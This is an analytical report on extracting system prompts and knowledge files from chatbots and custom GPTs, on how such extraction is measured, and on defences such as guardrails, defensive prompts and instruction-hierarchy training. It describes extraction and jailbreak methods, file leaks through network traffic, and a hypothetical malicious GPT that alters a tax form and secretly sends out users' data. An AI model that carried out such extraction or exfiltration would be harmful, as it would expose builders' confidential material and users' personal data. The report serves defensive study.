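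Other companies now distribute the toolkit too. The business software company Red Hat includes it in its platform for running AI models. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* provides sample configurations that check for words such as "password" and for numbers in the format of a social security number, much like the testers' first two detectors. That example checks only what the user types, so a social security number in the model's reply would pass. To prevent prompt extraction, another sample uses a language model to block any message that asks for the text of the system prompt.

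Until version 0.24.0, the toolkit could treat a content-safety check as passed if the model's verdict came back in a form it could not read, a more mundane fault than any in the 2023 tests. NVIDIA has changed this so that the error now shows up. It still warns developers in the *Guardrail Catalog* to use the example checking prompts only as a starting point.

NVIDIA's most detailed recent measurement, reported in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, used 215 conversations that NVIDIA put together for a sample company assistant running on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. A language model judged whether each reply followed the company's policies. NVIDIA recommends that people check a portion of such judgments.

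| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions and documents | 75% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content moderation | 83% | 1.29 seconds |
| Content moderation and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| All of these and topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

NVIDIA describes this as an improvement of 33 percent. The improvement looks larger when measured by the share of violations that got through, which fell from 25 percent to about 1 percent, while the rails added half a second of delay. But NVIDIA chose both the conversations and the policies, and only about a tenth of the conversations had more than one turn, whereas the jobs-report chatbot failed in long conversations. The results also include no separate figure for legitimate requests that the rails blocked by mistake.

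NVIDIA has also attacked the sample assistant with Garak, an automated scanner for weaknesses in language models. In the older results in *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, from about December 2023, adding rails improved protection against most kinds of attack. "DAN" jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, were an exception. Topical rails raised the share of these attacks that failed from 41 to 61 percent, but adding the moderation rails lowered it to 53 percent.

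A preview version of the same NVIDIA page has results for a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. The full set of rails stopped every attack in 14 of the 16 categories. It stopped only 11 percent in a category based on a method in which one model keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works on another. In a category that tests whether the chatbot will talk about unwanted topics, it stopped 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected model, although the configuration included rails meant to block such topics. According to both versions of the page, NVIDIA did not examine whether the rails also blocked legitimate requests.

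Maiorano (2026) later tested defences for a programming tutor in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*. NeMo Guardrails stopped all 369 attacks, which included attempts to obtain the system prompt and to get complete solutions to exercises. However, the rails also blocked 18 of 111 harmless questions (about 16 percent), which would make a tutor hard to use, and added roughly a second and a half of delay. The questions were synthetic, and because they were handled one at a time, the test could not measure the slow drift that defeated the jobs-report chatbot.

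The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the setting. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested the toolkit on a system that reads computer security logs, in which attackers can hide instructions. The toolkit raised the number of attacks caught from 50 to 189 out of 200 and wrongly blocked one harmless log entry, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Ordinary log entries rarely resemble requests to a chatbot, but a student asking for help with code may sound much like one trying to get the solution.

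The toolkit was far slower in that test than in NVIDIA's. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each entry that passed needed several language model calls in sequence. A security team might accept that delay for a log entry that nobody is waiting on, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's reply probably would not.

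## How much did custom GPTs give away?

A company that uses NeMo Guardrails can check what goes into its chatbot and what comes out, but builders of custom GPTs had no such checks to add. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on November 6, 2023. *Opening A Pandora's Box*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, reports that there were more than 30,000 public ones by the end of the year, before OpenAI had opened its own store for them.

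### The first 216

The best-known test took place within weeks of the launch. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) attacked 16 custom GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by other people, the latter taken from an independent online directory. With up to three attempts per attack, they obtained the system prompt from 210 of the 216 (97.2 percent).

| Custom GPTs | System prompt obtained | Files obtained |
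|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter off | 90 of 96 | 10 of 10 |
| Code interpreter on | 120 of 120 | 14 of 14 |
| All | 210 of 216 | 24 of 24 |

The paper reports a 100 percent success rate for extracting files and 97.2 percent for system prompts. The system prompt figure covers more than 200 chatbots, but the researchers tried for files only where a builder had uploaded some. The 100 percent therefore rests on 24 custom GPTs, too few to rule out a somewhat lower true rate.

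The researchers counted an attack as a success if it produced the information they were after, but the amount could vary. With the code interpreter on, a custom GPT might convert a knowledge file and offer it as a download. In one example without the code interpreter, the chatbot replied that the file was long and offered only the first 50 lines. That might cover the garden shop's whole supplier list, but not the repair manual. System prompts were sometimes cut short too, and Yu and colleagues found that asking again could produce the rest.

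Some of the extracted prompts and files contained an explicit instruction not to share them, which came out with the rest of the text, as it had with Bing Chat's "Sydney" rules. The researchers suggest that defensive prompts may explain the six failures, but their examples allow other explanations. One custom GPT returned only an error, and another asked the user to enter a valid description of a social media post. A chatbot with one narrow job may sometimes resist an attack because it treats everything it receives as input for that job.

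All six failures were among the custom GPTs without the code interpreter. This fits how the tool works, since it lets the model run programs during the conversation that can open the builder's files. A user can then ask the chatbot to process a file, which is what the tool is for, instead of asking it to recite the file. However, builders chose whether to switch the tool on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

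### What OpenAI's interface revealed

Yu and colleagues scanned each custom GPT before sending it any messages. They found that OpenAI's servers would answer certain requests with details the ordinary ChatGPT page did not show, including the names and sizes of the builder's files and the description of any outside service the custom GPT could call.

A file name alone can reveal a fair amount. If the garden shop had uploaded its supplier list under an obvious name, a competitor would have learned that the list existed and that the chatbot could read it. The service description shows how a builder has connected the chatbot to other software, which may be a large part of the builder's work. The researchers used the scan mainly so that they could ask for a particular file instead of guessing.

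This leak came from an ordinary software fault that didn't involve the language model, so neither a refusal nor any wording in the system prompt could have helped. OpenAI could fix it completely by having its servers check who was requesting the details or leave them out.

### Four experts against a defensive prompt

The main test used simple requests, so Yu and colleagues also tested how custom GPTs with added protection would fare against a skilled attacker. They took a defensive prompt that was popular at the time, from a Twitter thread with more than 588,000 views, and used it to protect a copy of the system prompt of OpenAI's image-making GPT. They then wrote a similar defensive prompt to protect a file. They put each defensive prompt in two custom GPTs, one with the code interpreter and one without, for four targets in total.

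The experts were four of the paper's own authors, all with experience of attacking language models. Each worked independently and had at most ten queries per target. The researchers told them the name of the file and whether the code interpreter was on, since an outsider could have found out both. The table gives the query on which each expert succeeded:

| Expert | System prompt, interpreter off | System prompt, interpreter on | File, interpreter off | File, interpreter on |
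|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 7th | 4th | 3rd |
| 2 | 9th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| 3 | Failed | 5th | 8th | 4th |
| 4 | Failed | 9th | 6th | 5th |

The defensive prompt made extraction harder when the code interpreter was off. The four experts extracted the system prompt only once in 39 queries. With the code interpreter on, they extracted it four times in 23 queries. In the main test, simple requests had extracted the system prompt from 90 of 96 custom GPTs without code interpreter, in three attempts or fewer.

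Still, the one expert who succeeded did so within ten queries, and a real attacker could have sent more. Ordinary users might have done worse than these four, but they can copy someone else's attack.

Yu and colleagues conclude that switching off the code interpreter significantly improves the protection of both system prompts and files. Their results support this much more strongly for system prompts than for files. With the code interpreter off, all four experts still extracted the secret file in at most eight queries, and one did so on the first. The file was a copy of a system prompt, so it was short enough to appear in a reply. Switching off the tool may protect a long document better, because a user would have to extract it piece by piece.

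The test used a 2023 model and one defensive passage for each kind of secret, so it cannot show how well other wordings or later models would resist extraction. The researchers advised keeping confidential information out of system prompts and not uploading confidential files.

### Files from popular GPTs

Users had created over 3 million custom GPTs by the time OpenAI opened its store in January 2024, so a sample of 216 is very small. *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) started from 8,000, chosen for their popularity and user ratings across eight categories. About one in six of these (1,331) had knowledge files.

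Testing so many custom GPTs was awkward because they could only be used through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI blocked common browser automation tools. Yan and colleagues wrote a program that controlled the mouse and keyboard of a real computer. It picked requests at random from a prepared collection, some written in plain language and some as computer commands. The researchers also kept to OpenAI's limit of 40 messages every three hours. That limit would barely have slowed the attack by Yu and colleagues, which at three messages per target could still reach more than a hundred targets a day.

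The program got 885 of the 1,331 custom GPTs, or 66 percent, to expose information about their files in the chat. That information could be file names or the general content of files, so the count includes chatbots that gave away much less than a full document.

Yan and colleagues also recorded the network traffic while using each custom GPT. They recovered 3,645 complete files from it, including a bank's internal audit records of transactions. The files came from 618 custom GPTs, or 46 percent of the custom GPTs that had files. The count covers every file recovered, and many builders may have uploaded nothing more secret than a public manual. The researchers also found 26 exposed files in formats that OpenAI did not support. Builders may have uploaded these by mistake, since their chatbots could not read them.

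The paper describes one builder who listed requests that the chatbot must refuse, such as a request for a download link. Even if a model follows these rules perfectly, the file will still leak if it travels over the network. Yan and colleagues present this transmission as necessary for custom GPTs to use files. That seems doubtful, because the model needs the relevant passages and runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser has no obvious need for the complete file.

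The two counts, 885 and 618, add up to 1,503. Since there were only 1,331 custom GPTs, at least 172 leaked in both ways. Somewhere between 66 percent and all of the custom GPTs leaked in at least one way.

### Attacks by the builder

The attacks so far involve users taking things from builders. Tao and colleagues at Purdue University looked at the whole platform, including what a dishonest builder could do to users. They used six standard categories of security threat, such as tampering and information disclosure, to identify 26 possible attacks. They confirmed 19 of them, at least in part, on the real system and left others untested to avoid affecting it.

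One example is a custom GPT that offers to correct a tax form. It fixes the grammar but also changes the user's social security number and secretly sends the personal data elsewhere. Another leads users to a malicious web address while ChatGPT displays only a trusted site's name. A malicious user could also attack other users, for instance by imitating a website that a popular custom GPT is known to visit.

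The figure of 19 out of 26 counts types of attack, so it does not measure how many custom GPTs were vulnerable or how many builders were dishonest. It does show that users also took a risk when they typed private details into a stranger's custom GPT. Builders cannot read users' conversations, but a custom GPT connected to an outside service can send that service part of what the user types. OpenAI warns that it does not control how such services use or store the data.

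### Comparing the counts

The largest sample comes from a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs. According to the online course provider Coursera, it found that 95 percent lacked sufficient security protection. That is close to the 97.2 percent for system prompts, but possibly by coincidence, since a chatbot can lack protection against many things besides extraction and the share that fails depends on what the researchers counted as sufficient.

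| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 custom GPTs | System prompt obtained | 97% |
| Yu and colleagues | 24 custom GPTs with files | File obtained | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,331 popular custom GPTs with files | File names or general content exposed in the chat | 66% |
| Yan and colleagues | The same 1,331 | Complete files in network traffic | 46% |
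| The study cited by Coursera | 14,904 custom GPTs | Insufficient security protection | 95% |
| Tao and colleagues | 26 types of attack | Attack at least partly confirmed | 19 of 26 |

Yu and colleagues got files from every custom GPT they tried, whereas Yan and colleagues got information about files from only two thirds, even though they counted file names too. Their different methods probably explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues knew what each file was called and tailored their requests to each target, while Yan and colleagues' program chose its requests at random. Yan and colleagues also tested popular custom GPTs, whose builders may have been more careful, and OpenAI may have improved the underlying model between the two studies. Neither study was designed to separate these causes.

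For a builder, the gap matters less than the two studies' shared finding that most of the custom GPTs with files they tested gave something away to people with no special access. Both studies also found that OpenAI's own systems disclosed information without involving the model, file names and sizes at first and later entire documents, so a better-trained model would not have prevented those disclosures.

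The four sources do not show how often anyone did this maliciously. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and Yu and colleagues deleted the prompts and files they had extracted from other people's chatbots. Without access to the conversations, a builder would have had trouble noticing a real theft.

### OpenAI's response

Yu and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. Whatever OpenAI changed as a result did not end the problem, since Yan and colleagues collected complete files from network traffic after the store had opened.

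OpenAI's current help article on GPTs also does little to warn builders that users might obtain their instructions or files. Its privacy section covers the use of conversations for training, what builders can see of users' chats, and how outside services handle data, but does not mention this risk.

### Retirement and the move to plugins

The standard retirement date for custom GPTs is December 11, 2026. The latest version of OpenAI's article gives a later date, February 28, 2027, for companies with an approved deferral and for FedRAMP workspaces, which meet the US government's security requirements for cloud services. Earlier versions of OpenAI's help pages, including *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, gave February 11 for both groups.

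The retirement affects all ChatGPT plans, though the details depend on the account. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that a public GPT made in an affected company workspace will disappear even for people who use it from a personal account. A builder can move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin, after which the original becomes read-only until its retirement date. People who could use the original may not have access to the plugin. Retiring a GPT doesn't remove any copies that users have already made of its prompts and files.

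A plugin's instructions come as "skills", which tell ChatGPT how to do a particular task. OpenAI describes the main file of a skill as plain text that people can share and reuse in other tools. Many builders of custom GPTs, by contrast, thought of their instructions as something to protect.

It is unclear whether someone who installs a plugin can read all of its instructions and files. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users to review a plugin's description, skills and apps in the directory, but it doesn't say whether they see the full text of a skill or only its name and a summary. Administrators of company workspaces can open the details of any skill on their administration page and download it, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*.

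Custom GPTs in company workspaces had three levels of access: some colleagues could only chat with a GPT, others could also view its settings, and others could edit it. For plugins, OpenAI describes settings for who may find and install one, and says that sharing a plugin does not let anyone edit it, but it does not describe a setting that lets people use a plugin without being able to view its contents. The documentation may just be incomplete, but a builder cannot safely assume that plugins have an equivalent of the chat-only permission.

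Even if ChatGPT's menus hide the text of a skill, the model still has to read it, so a user could presumably try to extract it with the same methods used on a custom GPT's instructions. But the percentages from the earlier studies don't apply to skills, because those tests used older models and a different product.

Dishonest builders are a concern with plugins too. Once a user has installed a plugin, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant, whereas people had to open or call up a custom GPT themselves. OpenAI gives a "Verified" badge to some plugins that it has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness, but cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review.

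Many builders are unhappy about the migration, judging by the OpenAI community forum. A thread about how it "raises access concerns" had 44 replies in mid-October 2026 and 112 a month later. Other builders complained about losing control and customisation, or said that a month of work had led to a dead end. In one thread, a user asked how others were earning money from plugins since the migration.

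Judging by their titles, most of these threads are about access, control and technical faults, and none mentions exposed instructions. But one poster reported in November that OpenAI's tool for creating plugins had no way to delete a skill or a file, which made mistakes effectively irreversible. If that is right, a builder who included a confidential document by accident would have no simple way to remove it.

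## How do researchers know that an extracted prompt is real?

Yu and colleagues counted 210 system prompts as extracted, but for other people's custom GPTs they had no originals to compare them with. Normally only the builder and the company hosting the chatbot have the original. Chatbots are very good at writing text that looks like a system prompt, so other people can't tell from appearance alone whether an extracted prompt is real.

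### Invented prompts

Zheng and colleagues reported success with all 41 models they tested, yet 11 of them named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of the 11 never named the right one, whatever the researchers tried. The researchers suspect that these models learned the wrong name from training data that included output from other companies' chatbots. A model could be wrong about its instructions just as consistently.

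The 100 percent success rate means only that each model gave similar descriptions in reply to different requests, with an agreement score of at least 0.7 out of 1. Only one model, xAI's Grok, produced what the researchers regard as the actual text of a prompt. Another 29 percent of the models described specific rules in some detail. The remaining 68 percent gave little more than a name and a general commitment to being helpful, honest and harmless, which most assistants would probably include in their replies with or without a system prompt. Some of the models may not have had a system prompt, because the researchers called them directly, and programmers who do that usually supply their own.

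### Checking against the original

The surest check is to supply the secret text yourself and compare it with what the model reveals. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) did this in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, testing 11 models with prompts from three public collections. Serpa and colleagues' random 16-character code makes the check stricter, because a model has practically no chance of guessing it. Such tests measure how readily a model leaks, but they can't show whether a text taken from a company's chatbot is genuine.

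Researchers can compare an extracted prompt with the original when the company has published it. xAI put Grok's system prompt online, and the version Zheng and colleagues extracted scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. They also tested two programming assistants whose source code is public, and their extractions scored 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Even a published prompt can be an unreliable check on an extraction, because companies keep editing their prompts. Zhang and colleagues extracted a system prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a public version dated nine days earlier. The extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. They think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime, rather than that the extraction was flawed, because requests in several languages had all produced the same text.

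If the owner confirms an extracted prompt, as Microsoft did when it acknowledged the "Sydney" rules, researchers know that version is real. Owners rarely do so, and a company that wants to keep its prompt secret has little reason to help.

### Agreement between attempts

When researchers don't have the original prompt to compare against, they mostly rely on asking the chatbot for it repeatedly. If the model is copying text from its context window, different requests should produce the same text, whereas an invented prompt will usually vary.

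Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They sent each chatbot up to 105 requests, then used a small model to estimate how much of the true prompt each reply contained by comparing it with the other replies. They had trained this model on 16,000 earlier extractions. When the model's confidence was above 90 percent, it was right more than nine times in ten for five of the six chatbot models they show, and about eight times in ten for the sixth.

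That is a good result, but each of these chatbots had a real prompt to find. Zheng and colleagues found a similarly close relationship between agreement and accuracy (a correlation of 0.94), again in tests with a known prompt. Neither result helps much in judging a model that has no system prompt but describes itself the same way every time.

The people who collect leaked prompts online use the same check. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 88 system prompts of commercial products from six such collections. The collections' maintainers told them that they repeat each extraction in separate chat sessions. Lin and colleagues then looked for each prompt's product in the other five collections and calculated the overlap between the two versions as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts.

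Lin and colleagues found a match for 50 of the 88 prompts. The overlap exceeded 70 percent for 22 of these, and eight were nearly identical. They take this as confirmation that the prompts are reliable, but the evidence seems weaker than that, since three quarters of the prompts either had no match or overlapped by 70 percent or less. The collections may also have copied from each other, in which case identical texts would prove little.

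But a low overlap doesn't show that a prompt is fake. One collection's text for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the second included full descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, their overlap could not exceed 60 percent. In other cases, the collections had recorded different versions of a product.

### Scoring a partial match

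Extractions are often incomplete or slightly garbled, so researchers who do have the original need a rule for what counts as success.

Exact match is the strictest measure. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, require the output to be identical to the prompt, so a reply that adds a greeting fails. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a looser rule, which requires every sentence of the prompt to appear somewhere in the output. Under either rule, one changed capital letter can make an otherwise successful extraction count as a failure, and a reply that reveals only the one sentence worth hiding also fails.

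Most researchers therefore also measure overlap, usually with ROUGE-L. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the prompt and the output, though not necessarily consecutively. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the number of words in the prompt, so it measures the share of the prompt that came out. Precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the output. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

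Suppose the garden shop's entire ten-word system prompt were "Take 15 percent off if customers found a lower price". The assistant replies, "Take a little off if customers found a lower price somewhere else." Eight of the reply's 12 words match the prompt in order.

| Output | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12-word reply | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Only the words "15 percent" | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.33 |

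The long reply is missing only the words "15 percent", which may be all a competitor wants to know. It still scores far higher than an output containing just those two words.

Researchers also set different thresholds for success. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt extraction, requires recall above 0.8, which the 12-word reply narrowly misses. Zhang and colleagues require at least 0.9. In one of their collections, GPT-3.5 leaked 81 percent of the prompts by that standard but 25 percent by their exact-match rule.

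High overlap can hide an important error. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) includes a prompt that asks whether someone would recommend an app and offers five possible answers. One reconstruction is identical except that it leaves out "Yes". It contains 21 of the 22 words, a recall of 0.95, but a chatbot built from it would not offer the most obvious answer.

To recognise paraphrases, researchers measure how similar two texts are in meaning. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Das and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or more as a success.

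Text-similarity scores handle negation badly. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings with an instruction to refuse to do so. The two instructions scored 84 out of 100 for similarity on ROUGE-L and 97 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words. A rewording of the first instruction that kept its meaning but changed the layout scored only 27 and 87.

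Finally, a language model can do the grading. In *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 received the true prompt, the attacker's request and the reply, and judged whether the reply revealed the prompt. The researchers checked its judgments on 1,000 attacks by hand and found no mistakes. But the question given to GPT-4 emphasised a password in the prompt, and spotting a password is easier than deciding whether a loose paraphrase reveals a business rule. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't measure how much of the prompt leaked.

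### Keywords, copies and later attacks

Li and colleagues' paper is mainly about agents, chatbots that carry out tasks such as operating a phone or a web browser. An agent's system prompt can run to thousands of tokens, and the user may see only the agent's actions. In one trial, an existing attack did steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more complex. The older studies used mostly short prompts, so their results may overstate how much leaks from a large commercial product.

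Li and colleagues also argue that the usual scores count the wrong words, because a long prompt contains plenty of filler that any attacker could guess. They have a language model list the prompt's important terms, such as the chatbot's role, its technical vocabulary and its restrictions, and calculate what share of these the extraction contains.

Against an agent that operates a phone, one older attack scored 68 out of 100 for similarity of meaning but recovered none of the important terms. A similarity score of 60 or 70 may therefore mean only that the extracted prompt and the real one describe the same sort of assistant. Keyword scores are also imperfect, because they depend on which terms the language model picks, and a rule and its opposite can contain the same terms.

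Two further measures concern what someone could do with the extracted prompt. One is functionality, meaning whether a copy built from the prompt behaves like the original. For agents, copies built from prompts extracted by the older attacks produced internal text fairly similar to the original's, but most completely failed to reproduce its actions.

The other is "adversarial utility", how much the extracted prompt helps in a later attack. Against chatbots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simple prompt injection worked 13 percent of the time. When the injection included an extracted prompt, it worked between 41 and 77 percent of the time, depending on the extraction method. This difference probably exaggerates the value of the prompts, because Li and colleagues also reworded the injection when they included one. The method that led to the 41 percent result had recovered almost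 none of the important terms, so the new wording may well account for much of the gain.

The choice of measure also affects how well a defence seems to work. Li and colleagues added a plain instruction to GPT-4o's system prompt telling it not to reveal the prompt, then repeated six attacks that were not designed to overcome such an instruction. For the most successful attack, the share of important terms recovered fell from 50 to 15 percent, while similarity of meaning fell only from 81 to 73. The share of terms recovered also fell for three other attacks and rose slightly for the remaining two, which had recovered very few to begin with.

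Zheng and colleagues ran their own test of a refusal instruction on four newer models and measured only similarity. They found an average reduction of 6 percent and called the instruction ineffective. Their attacks and models were different, but a keyword count might have given a more favourable result.

### How counting changes the headline

Researchers who agree on what a successful extraction is can still report very different rates. When Yu and colleagues had four experts attack a custom GPT with a defensive prompt and no code interpreter, one expert got the system prompt, on the ninth of ten permitted queries. That result supports any of these figures:

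| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Queries that worked | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| Experts who succeeded within eight queries | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Experts who succeeded within ten queries | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Custom GPTs that leaked at least once | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The last row matters most to a builder with a valuable secret, because one leak is enough to expose it. The first row is more useful for comparing two defences.

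Wang and colleagues' *Raccoon* shows the same effect on a larger scale. They tried 42 attacks of 14 kinds on seven models, all now obsolete, using the prompts of 197 real custom GPTs. For one version of GPT-3.5 without a defensive prompt, the best attack extracted 84 percent of the prompts. The best attack of each kind extracted 32 percent on average, and one of the 14 kinds worked on more than half of the prompts.

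The choice of measure even changes which model looks weakest. GPT-4 was the most vulnerable of the seven to a single attack, at 99 percent, but Llama 2 had the highest average, at 70 percent compared with 54 percent for GPT-4.

Rates also depend on whether a partial text counts. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, combined the replies to several queries to reconstruct the exact system prompts of 68 percent of 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. Yu and colleagues' rate of 97.2 percent is higher, but they did not require an exact copy. One truncated reply that they print contains only the standard introduction that OpenAI gives every custom GPT and stops just before the builder's instructions. A researcher who stopped there and counted the reply as a leak would be counting a text that included nothing the builder wrote.

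Small samples add another uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tried to extract files from 24 custom GPTs and succeeded with all of them. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 24 successes in a row is p^24, which falls to 5 percent when p is 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.88. So if the 24 were a random sample, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 88 percent.

The same calculation for system prompts, with 210 successes in 216, gives a lower limit of about 95 percent. This limit is higher than the previous one, despite the lower success rate, because the sample includes nine times as many custom GPTs. But both limits assume random sampling, and most of these custom GPTs came from a single online directory. If builders who list their work there are less careful than others, neither limit applies to custom GPTs in general.

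## Does telling or training a chatbot to keep a secret work?

The easiest way to make a chatbot leak less is to add a defensive prompt, which takes no programming and works with any model, including the one behind a custom GPT. The company that makes the model can also train it to prioritize the builder's instructions over the user's. Both methods stop many of the attacks in published tests, but people who keep changing their approach have still extracted secrets.

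### A plain order

The usual defensive prompt is a single sentence. Jawad and Brunel measured how much such a sentence helps, as a comparison for their own method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), which they published in November 2025. They gave three OpenAI models 30 system prompts of the kind a customer service or education chatbot might have, and attacked them with 59 requests from the *Raccoon* benchmark. Another language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the system prompt. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

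| Model | No defence | Plain order | Decoy | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 32% | 4% |

The plain order helped all three models, but unevenly. It cut successful attacks by more than half on GPT-4o-mini but by only about a seventh on GPT-4.1-mini. The decoy, a fake instruction placed ahead of the real ones to mislead the attacker, made GPT-4o-mini leak slightly more often than with no defence.

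GPT-5-mini rarely repeated its instructions word for word. Jawad and Brunel found that 42 percent of attacks on the undefended model succeeded when paraphrases counted, but only 2 percent did when a reply had to reproduce at least 90 percent of the prompt's words in order. A builder who searched only for copied text would have missed most of this model's leaks.

### Rewriting the instructions

A builder can also spell out in more detail what the model must keep secret. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) had a reasoning model do this before the chatbot was deployed. The reasoning model turned a brief statement that something was confidential into a list of rules, none of which mentioned particular attacks. The rules covered parts of the secret and anything that would help someone reconstruct it,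 required the chatbot to refuse requests that would expose the secret indirectly, and put confidentiality above any other request from the user.

The researchers tested the rewritten prompts with requests for the hidden content in another form. They used only system prompts that the models had kept secret when asked directly. Against the group of requests that worked best on average, rewriting cut the leak rate from 74 to 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 98 to 67 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 96 to 76 percent for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Against another group, rewriting made no difference to Llama's leak rate.

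These are large reductions for a one-off edit, at least for some models. However, the model that rewrote the prompts also judged whether they had leaked, with people checking only a sample of its judgments. The experiment measured only leaks, so it can't show whether the stricter rules made the chatbots less useful. One rewritten prompt forbids the model from even acknowledging that its secret exists. That is fine for a password, but the garden shop's assistant has to give qualifying customers the 15 percent discount, which it can hardly do without acknowledging that the discount exists.

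### Searching for better wording

PSM automates the search for a good defensive prompt and tries to deal with the problem of usefulness at the same time. It looks for a short passage S, which Jawad and Brunel call a shield, to add to the end of the system prompt P. The goal is to

minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ,

where L measures how much leaks, U measures how useful the chatbot remains, and τ is the lowest usefulness the builder will accept.

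To calculate L, the software sends the chatbot 50 attacks. It scores each reply by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the system prompt that came out. An attacker needs only one good reply, so the highest of the 50 scores matters most. But the highest score alone is a poor guide for a search, because a shield that stopped 49 attacks would get no credit for it if the last one still worked. Jawad and Brunel therefore use a smoothed maximum:

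L = (1/β) × ln(e^(βr₁) + e^(βr₂) + … + e^(βr₅₀))

Here r₁ to r₅₀ are the scores for the 50 replies, and β, set to 10, controls how strongly the highest score dominates. If no reply contains anything from the prompt, all the scores are zero and L is ln(50)/10, or about 0.39.

The search can stop once L is below 0.65 and U is at least 0.9. That standard is fairly loose, because L would still be under 0.65 if one attack recovered 64 percent of the prompt and the other 49 recovered nothing.

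To measure usefulness (U), the software has GPT-4o write reference answers to ordinary questions that suit the chatbot. It measures how close in meaning the chatbot's answers are to these references, divides the similarity with the shield by the similarity without it, and averages the results. A U of 0.9 means that the shield has made the answers about a tenth less similar to the references. Lower shield scores are better, and if U falls below the limit, the software adds 100 times the shortfall to the score. A shield with a U of 0.85 therefore gets a penalty of 5, far more than it could gain by preventing leaks.

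GPT-4o-mini, a language model, writes five shields, and the software tests them all. The software then gives the model up to ten of the best shields so far, with their scores, and the model writes five more. This continues for up to ten rounds. The builder doesn't need access to the internals of the chatbot's model, and the finished shield is ordinary text that adds almost nothing to the cost of a reply. The search costs more, because the software has to test every candidate against all 50 attacks and the ordinary questions.

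None of the 59 attacks behind the table above was among the 50 used in the search, so memorising the test alone can't explain the PSM results. Jawad and Brunel also tried 22 polite requests and 110 commands meant to override the instructions. With the shields, between 2 and 13 percent of these succeeded, depending on the model and the type of request. On a second set of 30 system prompts, the success rate was at most 6 percent for every combination of model and attack collection.

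The shields seem to have done little harm to ordinary answers. Average usefulness (U) ranged from 99.7 to 114.8 percent of its original level. U is an average of ratios, so a few questions whose original answers scored very low can push it above 100 percent, and the higher figures probably don't mean that the shields made the chatbots better.

The success rates are also averages over all attacks and system prompts. GPT-5-mini's rate of 8 percent means that, on average, nearly five of the 59 attacks worked on each prompt. The rate doesn't show whether every prompt leaked under a few attacks or a few badly protected prompts leaked under many, which matters to a builder with one prompt to protect.

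The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not adjust to the chatbot's refusals. Jawad and Brunel caution that a shield may not work against kinds of attack missing from the search, and they leave attacks spread over several messages to future work.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

A defensive prompt works only if the model gives the builder's words more weight than the user's. OpenAI began to train for this explicitly with the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which ranks the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and web pages last. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

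The researchers used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been made at the highest rank. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

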